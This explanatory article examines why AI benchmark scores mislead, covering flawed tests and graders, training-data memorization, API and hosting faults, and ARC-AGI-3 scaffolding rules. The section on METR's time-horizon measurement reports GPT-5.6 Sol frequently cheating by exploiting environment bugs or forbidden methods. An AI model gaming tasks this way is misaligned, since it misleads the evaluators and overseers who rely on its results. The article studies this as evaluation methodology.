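SWE-bench marks a solution by running two groups of tests on the changed code. One group fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other already passes on the original code and checks that the fix has not broken anything else. The model sees neither group and gets credit only if every test passes.

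A program can grade short answers by comparing the model's reply with a reference answer. Finding the letter in a multiple-choice reply is already error-prone, and formulas are harder because people can write the same formula in many ways. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists check six physics benchmarks. One question on PHYBench asks for the tension in a rope around three balls, with a fourth ball of the same weight P on top. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer is √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the reference answer, but PHYBench's scoring program gave the model zero.

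The researchers removed flawed PHYBench questions and replaced the program with a language model as judge. The scores, averaged over four attempts, changed as follows:

| Model | Original scoring, 100 questions | Corrected scoring, 87 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% |

Removing 13 questions could have raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 30.5% at most, so nearly all of its gain must come from how the answers were marked. Gemini's 20-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol also disappeared. The original marking program had apparently penalised some models more than others for the way they write formulas.

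A second model can recognise equivalent answers more easily than a fixed rule can, and benchmarks such as SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, use one as the grader. But model graders also make mistakes. UGPhysics combines fixed rules with a model as judge, and the physicists blamed the grader in only three of the 22 UGPhysics cases they checked. They checked only questions on which every answer had been marked wrong, so their check doesn't measure how often the judge accepts wrong answers.

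On τ-bench, a second model plays the customer. The evaluator tells this model the customer's situation and wishes, and the agent has to find out what the customer wants by talking to it. If the simulated customer leaves out an order number or ends the conversation too early, the agent may fail even though it did nothing wrong. Epoch AI says the choice of customer model can have a sizable effect on the score. To compare agents fairly, an evaluator should therefore use the same customer model for all of them, because if each agent talks to a copy of itself, the customer changes along with the agent.

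### How faulty tests limit a score

Even a correctly run test suite gives the wrong result if the tests are wrong. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the problems.

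In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. In one, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem did not mention. One of these problems describes a single missing solution to an equation, but its tests come from a change that fixed three separate problems.

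The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Epoch AI had earlier checked 40 of the problems that none of five leading systems solved and found 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved problems implied that about 6% of the benchmark was flawed, and Epoch has put the overall error rate at 5–10%. Epoch's method could miss a flawed problem if several systems happened to pass its tests.

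The effect of such flaws depends on whether models can pass the faulty tests anyway. Let q be the share of flawed tasks, a the model's success rate on sound tasks and g its pass rate on flawed ones. The score is then

S = (1 − q)a + qg.

If 16.4% of tasks are flawed and no model ever passes one, a perfect model scores only 83.6%. Two models that solve 80% and 90% of the sound tasks would score 66.9% and 75.2%, which shrinks the gap between them from ten points to about eight. Near the limit, progress seems to stop even if models are still improving. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit.

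Claude Opus 5 nevertheless exceeded 83.6%, reaching 97% by September 2026 in Vals AI's archived SWE-bench results. If Vals used all 500 problems, Opus 5 failed only 15 and must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI's reviewers called flawed. Some of these may have been very difficult rather than impossible. Models may also have guessed what the tests checked for, or seen the fixes during training.

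OpenAI found evidence of such training exposure. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter from a later Django release, and the tests required this parameter although the problem did not explicitly ask for it. When prompted, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some original fixes. Part of the improvement above 80% may therefore come from memorization, although the published scores don't show how much.

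OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation a few months later. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. A further review by AI agents and a researcher confirmed 200 of these, and a separate review by engineers identified 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

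Some SWE-bench Pro tasks raise scores because their tests cover so little that an incomplete fix can pass. This was the problem the engineers named most often for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents. The best score had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. A score above 70% therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI overestimated the number of broken tasks.

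OpenAI also says that frontier models improved on SWE-bench Pro from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure matches GPT-5's score under Scale's original limits on spending and turns, which held models back, so some of the apparent 57-point improvement probably comes from looser limits. Faulty tests also affect the final figure by an unknown amount.

### When a correction looks like progress

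Epoch AI made a much larger correction to its own benchmark in June 2026. FrontierMath had 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1–3 and the 50 hardest in Tier 4. The model submits each answer as a short Python program, and a script compares the result with the reference answer. Epoch AI had known of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and had assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

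After human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page gives the new total as 338. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), model rankings stayed similar but all scores rose. The newly released Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

In an earlier post, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the record on the uncorrected problems was 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, both for GPT-5.4 Pro. A reader who plots these results next to Fable 5's will see jumps of 37 and 50 points. Epoch AI provides a way to estimate how much of this comes from the correction. For an index that combines many benchmarks, it rescales old FrontierMath scores so that the maximum possible score is 100%, using error rates of 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4. For GPT-5.4 Pro this gives

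50 / 0.57 ≈ 88% on Tiers 1–3 and 38 / 0.60 ≈ 63% on Tier 4.

On this estimate, the correction alone could explain the whole jump on Tiers 1–3 and about half the jump on Tier 4. The rescaling assumes that models never got credit for a flawed problem. If GPT-5.4 Pro did, the method overstates its ability, and more of the jump was real. Only rerunning GPT-5.4 Pro on the corrected set would settle this. The newsletter nevertheless said the new version showed "a significant increase in AI math capabilities".

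Small corrections also matter when a benchmark has few questions. According to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch fixed two of the tier's 48 private problems in January 2026. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch could rescore stored answers. The other had a faulty problem statement, so Epoch had to rerun the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10%. GPT-5.2 Pro got both right. Each problem is worth 2.1 points, so the fixes could have raised its score by up to 4.2 points without any change to the model.

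The way an owner or auditor looks for errors can also favour particular models. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a study of mathematics questions, corrected four answers during its evaluation rounds, and three of the new answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's. These corrections may all be right, but an owner who checks only the questions a model is marked wrong on will find errors that lowered that model's score and miss errors that raised it.

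A weakness of the physics audit is that, for four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. They kept 116 of the 202 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The score rose because the corrected set had far fewer questions; the average number of correct answers fell slightly, from about 95 to 91. Leaving out questions with wrong reference answers is reasonable, but the higher score is not evidence that the model can solve more physics problems than before.

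### The time horizon and the treatment of cheating

METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, is counted in a skilled person's working time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It records how often the agent completes each one and fits a curve to the results:

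P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. If an agent completes most of even the longest tasks, the curve does not reach one half within the range of task lengths METR has tested, so the horizon is an extrapolation.

METR usually counts a run as a failure if the agent cheats, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the environment or using methods that the task forbids. This choice mattered less when cheating was rare. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini reports that METR detected cheating attempts in about 1% of o3's runs and estimated a time horizon of about an hour and a half.

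In June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on the scoring rule:

| Runs with detected cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

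The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all the estimates use the same model, scaffold and runs. For comparison, METR had put the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the top of that range is less than five times the bottom.

Each rule has a problem. Counting cheating as failure keeps the method the same as for earlier models, but a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do as required. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for estimating a horizon of this length. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as robust.

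The choice also determines how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with its rivals. At 11.3 hours, Transformer notes, it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. METR says the scaffold's prompts and the tasks' exact wording can also affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators could get different horizons even under the same scoring rule.

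METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the conclusion depends partly on the developer's own tests. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

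## Reaching the model through an API: what developers and hosts control

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its own scaffold and scoring rules, but the model ran on computers that METR did not control. Most evaluators also lack this control because they reach models through an API. Epoch AI considers faults at API providers the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for new models.

### The path of a request

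A request passes through several layers of software on its way to the model.

| Stage | What it does | What can change without the evaluator's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Software kit (SDK) | Turns a line of the evaluator's code into a web request | Default settings, and how long it waits for a reply |
| API endpoint | Sets the format of requests and replies | Which features work, and whether the model's earlier reasoning stays in the conversation |
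| Aggregator | Passes the request to one of several hosts | Which host answers, and whether every setting reaches it |
| Host | Runs the model and charges for it | Output limits, rate limits, sampling settings and added system prompts |
| Inference engine | The program that carries out the model's calculations | The format of the model's input, the reading of its tool requests, and numerical shortcuts |
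| Hardware | The chips on which the engine runs | The type of chip, and how the host splits the model across several |

Some of these differences are ordinary business choices. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that serve open-weight models, finds that hosts charge similar prices for a popular model but differ in speed, context window and the request formats they accept. A host can also update its software at any time, so the results of an earlier check may no longer hold.

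### Endpoints that drop the model's reasoning

Nearly every host accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's Chat Completions endpoint, so an evaluator can write the code once and use it for many models. This format has no standard way to send a model's earlier reasoning back to it. Suppose an agent fixing a bug plans to read one file and then check two others. If the scaffold returns the first file's contents without the earlier reasoning, the model has to work out its plan again. OpenAI's newer Responses API keeps the reasoning, either on OpenAI's servers or in encrypted form for the scaffold to send back.

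Epoch AI cites two figures for the effect of the API endpoint: up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified for OpenAI's Responses API, and 23 points on τ-bench for the API of MiniMax, a Chinese developer. Each figure comes from the company that sells the API, and the company's original claim is narrower than Epoch AI's.

OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* reports a 3% improvement "in SWE-bench" from internal tests with the same prompt and setup, but does not specify SWE-bench Verified. An older OpenAI guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, attributes a gain of about 3% to passing reasoning back to the model. That guide dates from the release of o3 and o4-mini, so the figure may describe only those models. OpenAI doesn't give the scores being compared, so 3% could mean three percentage points or a relative increase, such as from 70% to about 72%. Coffey and Mital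 (2025), in *Why we built the Responses API*, report a 5% gain for GPT-5 on τ-bench, also without the scores.

MiniMax (2025) does publish scores for its M2 model, with earlier reasoning kept and with it discarded:

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning discarded | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau², a later version of τ-bench | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
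| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

The 23-point gain is the largest of five differences, and it is not a gap between MiniMax's API and a competitor's. MiniMax offers a Chat Completions-format endpoint that returns the reasoning in an extra field, which the evaluator has to send back. Someone who uses MiniMax's own API but omits that field would presumably get the lower score. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain is close to OpenAI's 3%, perhaps because an agent saves much of its progress on a coding task in the files it edits, whereas its plan for handling a customer may exist only in its reasoning.

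Some developers return an error to expose this otherwise hidden loss. Xiaomi's *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products* says that its API rejects a request if the conversation includes tool calls and the earlier reasoning is missing. The loss doesn't affect GPQA Diamond, but it could distort published comparisons on agent benchmarks. For example, Epoch AI's use of Chat Completions may have lowered OpenAI's models' scores by a few points. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* also discusses retained reasoning, along with compaction.

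### Epoch's experiment with hosts

For open-weight models, the evaluator also has to choose a host. Epoch AI tested how much this matters by running GPQA Diamond with the same code on several hosts, changing only the host. It tested five models: gpt-oss-120b at all three levels of reasoning effort, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B Instruct, Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2 Instruct. It averaged each score over four runs, retried each question up to three times after an error, and marked it wrong if the error remained. OpenRouter, an aggregator, paid for the requests on its platform, but Epoch says it kept full editorial control.

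Scores differed between hosts for every model. The widest published spread is for GLM-4.6, which Epoch tested on 15 hosts. The Decoder reads the chart as about 80% on Together and on Fireworks, and below 40% on Mancer and AtlasCloud. Epoch found these faults:

| Fault | Hosts that Epoch names |
|---|---|
| Rate-limit errors (the host refuses requests because too many have arrived), mostly with GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter | Fireworks through OpenRouter, GMICloud, Mancer, Parasail, DeepInfra, SiliconFlow |
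| Empty or cut-off replies, although the reply was within the output limit | AtlasCloud, Mancer, Fireworks through OpenRouter |
| An output limit lower than the host advertised | SiliconFlow, Friendly, Cerebras |
| An output limit too low for the test, so Epoch left the host out | Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras, for gpt-oss-120b |
| No reply within ten minutes | None |
| Text that repeats until it reaches the output limit | None |
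| A reasoning-effort setting that did not arrive correctly from OpenRouter | Amazon Bedrock, for gpt-oss-120b |

Fireworks did well when Epoch called it directly but returned errors and cut-off replies through OpenRouter. So the host's copy of the model was probably sound, and the problem was in the connection or the limits on OpenRouter's traffic. On Bedrock, gpt-oss-120b performed the same at low, medium and high effort. An evaluator who tested only the high setting would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

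Epoch AI also ran GLM-4.6 on the retail tasks of τ-bench, with the same host serving both the agent and the simulated customer. That test measures what a user of the host would get, but it can't separate a fault in the agent from a fault in the simulated customer.

### How the treatment of errors widens the gaps

Suppose a model answers a share a of the questions correctly when it replies, and a share e of the questions still has no reply after all the retries. If missing replies count as wrong and are spread evenly over the questions, the score is

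S = a(1 − e).

If a model gets 80% of questions right when its replies arrive, but the host fails to deliver half of them, the score is 40%. The drop from 80% to 40% is roughly the gap between the best and worst hosts of GLM-4.6, so the worst host could be running the model correctly but failing to deliver half the replies.

Retries can still leave this many replies missing, because rate-limit errors are not independent. They occur when the evaluator or the aggregator is sending too many requests, so a retry a few seconds later will often fail for the same reason. If failures were independent, even a host that failed half the time would fail all four attempts on only 6% of the questions (0.5⁴).

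Counting errors as failures makes sense for someone choosing a host for a product, because a missing reply is useless to a customer. It is less relevant to the scores Epoch normally publishes, because on its benchmarking hub Epoch reruns failed questions until no errors remain, except in extreme cases. Leaving failed questions out of the total would distort the score in a different way, because timeouts and cut-offs probably fall mostly on the hardest questions.

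Rerunning the questions removes rate-limit errors but does not fix a low output limit or a lost effort setting, because those faults recur on every run. They are therefore more likely to affect a published score, even though they may account for a smaller part of the gaps in Epoch's experiment.

Epoch AI found that hosts served GLM-4.6, then a new model, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Newly released models usually come with bugs that hosts fix over the following weeks, but independent evaluators want to publish as soon as possible. A new model's first independent score is therefore the most likely to be too low, which understates its improvement over its predecessor. The gap between GLM-4.6 and Qwen3 may also reflect a difference other than age, because the Qwen3 version that Epoch used has no separate thinking mode, so its replies were probably shorter and less likely to hit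 a limit.

### Inference engines, chat templates and quantisation

Most hosts run open-weight models with a public inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, often with their own modifications. Before a conversation reaches the model, software applies a chat template, which joins the messages into one text and marks where each begins and who wrote it. The developer trained the model on one exact format, and a small departure from it can make the model's output much worse. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce Moonshot AI's tool-calling results for Kimi K2, and advises using only versions of the model released after corrections to its chat template.

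The engine also affects the arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. When two next words are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text that follows may differ. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing a single component within one engine altered the text on 39 to 55% of prompts. It also cites a study by Pape and colleagues in which one small reasoning model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by 16.6 points across five engines with the same weights, prompts, numerical precision and hardware. Part of the gap came from default settings that an evaluator could correct, and part from optimisations that hosts need to serve many users at once.

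A gap of that size seems unusual. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that accuracy often differed by several points between engines, but the order of the models stayed the same in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The models in that study were mostly far apart, so the result is weak evidence that the order of two close rivals would hold. In many cases the engines disagreed on more individual answers than the change in accuracy suggested. If a new engine turns five right answers into wrong ones and four wrong answers into right ones, nine answers have changed but the number of correct answers has fallen by only one.

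Pape and colleagues also found that, among papers whose researchers ran models locally and released no code, only about 36% named the engine.

Quantisation means storing the model's weights with fewer bits. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits, so a host can serve the smaller version on fewer chips. The loss of accuracy depends on the model and the method. Using 4 bits is a problem only if the developer recommends more, and OpenAI itself released gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format. According to Epoch, how the host divides a model among its chips also has a small but measurable effect.

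### Repeated comparisons of hosts

In August 2025 the evaluation company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, 32 times on each host. Willison (2025) lists the median scores in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*. Six hosts scored 93.3%, Parasail 90.0%, Groq 86.7%, Amazon 83.3% and Microsoft's Azure 80.0%. CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of models, scored 36.7%.

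A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting and ran every request at medium. By 20 August, Azure and Groq had both risen to 93.3%. On the 30-problem test, Azure's rise meant four more correct answers, and it came entirely from changes at the host. Amazon was then at 80.0%, with no public explanation. Epoch later found that the effort setting was not being passed correctly from OpenRouter to Amazon, which may partly explain Amazon's score if Artificial Analysis also reached Amazon through OpenRouter.

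Artificial Analysis (2026) began making this comparison regularly a year later. Its Endpoint Accuracy Index, announced on 4 August, compares each host's version of a model with a copy that Artificial Analysis runs itself from the official weights. The index tests tool calling (500 tasks, 3 times each), reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam (250 questions, 10 times each) and recall from long documents (25 questions, 10 times each). It divides the host's score on each test by the reference copy's score and averages the three ratios.

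The first results covered three models:

- On GLM-5.2, the hosts with the tightest output limits scored half the reference or less on Humanity's Last Exam.
- On gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22% on tool calling, against 37% for the reference. Some also produced far less reasoning at the same effort setting.
- On DeepSeek V4 Pro, most hosts matched the reference within the margin of error, and DeepSeek's own endpoint scored slightly above it.

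These results suggest that hosting faults don't always disappear with time. After a year of serving gpt-oss-120b, hosts still differed in how they handled its tool calls, yet they had less trouble with the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro. The developer's choice of format may matter as much as the model's age.

An average of three ratios can hide a serious fault in one area. A host that scores 22% instead of 37% on tool calling, or 59% of the reference score, but matches the reference on the other two tests, gets (59 + 100 + 100) / 3 ≈ 86%. For an agent benchmark, the 59% is the relevant figure. However, the index uses subsets that overrepresent hard tasks, so the gaps are probably larger than on the full benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* describes the results as dated snapshots, not continuous monitoring.

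### Serving faults in closed models

Outsiders can't run their own copy of a closed model, so they have no independent copy to compare the API against and largely depend on the developer to disclose faults. Anthropic has published several accounts of such faults. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs on its API, the first of which began on 5 August 2025. The bugs overlapped, which made them hard for Anthropic's own engineers to diagnose. In the same month, according to a company notice that Willison quotes, a faulty update lowered the quality of some Claude Opus 4.1 replies for 56.5 hours. An evaluator who tested the model during those hours would have published a score for a damaged service, and could not have told which replies to discard.

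A later episode affected Anthropic's products but not its API. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium because high effort caused long delays. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that the company reversed the change on 7 April and that a caching bug had appeared in the meantime. A test that used Claude Code as a scaffold at its default effort that March therefore ran under different conditions from the same test in February, although the model's name was the same.

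Other developers may have had similar faults without disclosing them, so Anthropic's disclosure is not evidence that its service is less reliable than theirs.

### Checking a host before a test

Developers of open-weight models have an interest in these checks because users blame a bad host's results on the model. Moonshot AI first released a tool to check Kimi K2's tool calls. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documentation, it sends a fixed set of conversations to a host and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's own API.

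Moonshot released a broader version with Kimi K2.6, and *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists its six checks. One tests whether the host enforces the required sampling settings, two test the handling of images, and the others cover tool calls, a full coding task and long mathematical answers. The long answers are meant to expose memory bugs and quantisation damage that shorter tests miss. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix faults before release. It found that many of the odd scores users had reported came from the users' own sampling settings, so its API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode.

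Moonshot's tool compares hosts with Moonshot's own paid API. If a host fails the check, its output differs from that API's, usually because the host has a fault but possibly because Moonshot does. Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by using a self-hosted reference.

An evaluator can do most of the checking without special tools:

1. Run a public benchmark on the host, using the developer's settings, and see whether the developer's score comes back. The benchmark should need replies as long as those in the real test. Cerebras and Novita matched the best hosts of gpt-oss-120b on AIME in August 2025, but Epoch later had to leave both out of its GPQA Diamond runs because their output limits were too low.
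2. Fix the host and the model version. An aggregator may switch hosts between requests unless the evaluator tells it not to. A short model name may also point to a newer version later on. In one of OpenAI's examples, a program requests "o4-mini" and the reply names the version as "o4-mini-2025-04-16". The evaluator should store that longer name and the date with every result.
3. Record errors, empty replies, cut-off replies and wrong answers separately, and rerun the errors before calculating a score.
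4. Send a question that needs a very long reply, to find out where the host really stops. The waiting time also needs checking. A reply of 32,000 tokens takes more than ten minutes at any speed below about 53 tokens per second.
5. Compare the number of tokens at low and high reasoning effort. If they are about the same, the setting is probably not reaching the model. Artificial Analysis found that the worst hosts of GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced roughly half as many output tokens as the reference, so a simple count can reveal a fault before anyone marks an answer.

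None of these steps proves that the host is running the advertised model and not a cheaper one. Researchers have developed statistical tests for that, but honest hosts can fail them. *AgentProv* (2026) shows that system prompts added by a host can make a text-based test falsely report a swapped model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, 2026) finds the same problem when a reseller overrides the user's settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for such legitimate differences by calibrating its test on many configurations of the real model. The test's false-alarm rate stayed below 7% on 26 honest endpoints. When one reply in ten came from another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

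Quantisation can be harder to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) concludes that the chance of detecting it depends on both the model and the test questions. A false positive caused by an overridden setting is still useful to an evaluator, because that setting may also change the benchmark score.

### Private questions and the cost of checking

The developer's own API is the natural reference for an open-weight model, since the developer knows best how to run it. But Epoch AI says that these APIs often offer weaker data security guarantees than third-party hosts do. If a developer keeps the private questions from a benchmark run through its API, they could end up in the training data of its next model.

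The simplest way to retain a model's reasoning between requests on OpenAI's API is to let OpenAI store the conversation, and the Responses API stores replies by default. An evaluator can get the same benefit without a stored copy by switching storage off and sending the reasoning back in encrypted form. OpenAI's servers still have to process the questions as plain text, so the evaluator has to trust the company's promise to discard them.

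For open-weight models, an evaluator can run public questions on both the developer's API and a trusted third-party host, compare the results, and then send the private questions only to the third party. This is cheaper than running the model in-house, but it depends on the host not changing between the two tests and on the public questions exposing the same faults the private ones would. If the evaluator uses an aggregator, another company also handles the questions.

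Running the model in-house solves the security problem but requires expensive hardware. Artificial Analysis used a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips for each of its three references. Moonshot's full set of checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, or about 240 chip-hours. Checking hosts through their APIs is also expensive. The Artificial Analysis suite involves 4,250 task attempts per endpoint, and the long-document questions alone use about 25 million input tokens. Even with sponsored credits, Epoch limited its host experiment to four runs, fewer than the 8 to 32 that are usual for GPQA Diamond.

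Much of this work is the same whether the evaluator then runs one benchmark or fifty. A large organisation can spread it over many tests, and a developer already has a working copy of its own model. A university group testing one open model for one paper has to run the same checks or do without them. Epoch AI says that problems with API access particularly slow down academics and hobbyists. Published host comparisons can save such groups some of the work, but only for the models they cover and only until a host changes its setup.

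## A worked case: one model, two harnesses and two scores on ARC-AGI-3

On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, retained reasoning and compaction together raised the best score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 62.7% to 99.9%. Both scores come from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, which owns the benchmark and runs the official tests.

### The games and the score

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and acts by pressing one of a few keys or clicking on a cell. No instructions explain the rules or the goal. The game waits for each action, so quick reactions don't help. Every game has several levels, and later levels combine rules the player has to discover in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games at least two of them finished.

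ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps another 55, the semi-private set, for testing commercial models through their APIs, and the last 55 for a competition. Official scores of commercial models come from the semi-private set.

The score depends on how many actions the model needs. If a typical successful human needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

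(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 1 for levels that the model finishes faster than the human. A level it does not finish scores zero. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A model that finishes three of the five levels as efficiently as the human gets (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40% for the game. If it takes twice as many actions, each level score falls to a quarter and the game score to 10%.

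This formula makes the score very sensitive to memory. A model that doesn't retain what a button does has to press it again, and each extra press lowers the score. If better memory halves the number of actions a model takes on a level, its score on that level quadruples, and it may also reach levels it hadn't reached before.

ARC Prize adjusted the scoring soon after the launch. In March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described the human baseline as the second-best of ten players and ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 0.37%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. The April revision of the paper uses the middle player among those who completed the level, and ranks Opus first at 0.50% and Gemini second at 0.40%. The order meant little because every model scored below 1%. An easier baseline can only raise a level's score, yet GPT-5.4 fell from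 0.26% to 0.20%, so something else must also have changed.

### The rule of March 2026

ARC Prize announced that its official leaderboard would use no harness. Every model received the same short system prompt, which begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." ARC Prize gave the models no tools, although it could not rule out hidden tool use within a company's API.

The paper's first reason is that people who have seen the games can write solutions into a scaffold. ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing software that replays human moves and scores 100% on the public games. The second is that people who have not seen a particular game can still write in strategies that suit games of this kind. In both cases the score partly measures the scaffold designers' intelligence. ARC Prize wants to know how close models are to general intelligence, and it argues that a generally intelligent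 system would need no such help, since the human testers got none.

In practice, "no harness" meant a minimal scaffold, because a model cannot play the games without any scaffold. In the official prompt, ARC Prize tells the model that its entire reply will be carried over to the next turn. This is a simple form of memory, so ARC Prize still had to decide what information the model would keep between turns.

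ARC Prize supported the rule with an experiment. It hired researchers to build scaffolds for three of the public games, then ran these scaffolds on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. A scaffold from Duke University let the model search its own history by writing Python code. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the scaffold and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the scaffold. The paper concludes that a scaffold's performance on games its designers have seen does not carry over to unseen ones. The Decoder's launch report also describes TR87 as known and BP35 as unfamiliar.

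But the paper names the three games that the researchers built the Duke scaffold for, and neither TR87 nor BP35 is among them. The scaffold worked almost perfectly on one game it was not built for and failed on another. This suggests that it transfers unreliably, which is a weaker conclusion than the paper's. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where outsiders report their own results, the Duke team lists a score of 50.2% on the public set for an agent that closely matches the paper's description. Three games out of 25 can contribute at most 12 percentage points, so if this is the same agent, at least 38 points came from the other 22 games.

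An agent with code and memory can still score poorly. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, to the public games and gave it both, and it scored 5.2%. The leaderboard table does not list the model behind either result, so the scaffolds may explain little of the gap between the two scores.

The experiment better supports another of the paper's conclusions, that Opus's zero on TR87 without a scaffold did not come from an inability to read the grid or send valid actions. Opus could do both, since it could solve TR87 with the scaffold.

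### OpenAI's objection

Scores stayed very low in the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July.

Five days later, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its staff had looked at Sol's runs and blamed two features of the official scaffold. After every action, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

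That limit is tighter than it sounds. A grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, and at one character or more per cell the conversation can hold at most

175,000 / 4,096 ≈ 42

grids. The sixth level of one public game takes about 50 actions, according to the paper. A model could therefore lose sight of the start of a level before reaching the end.

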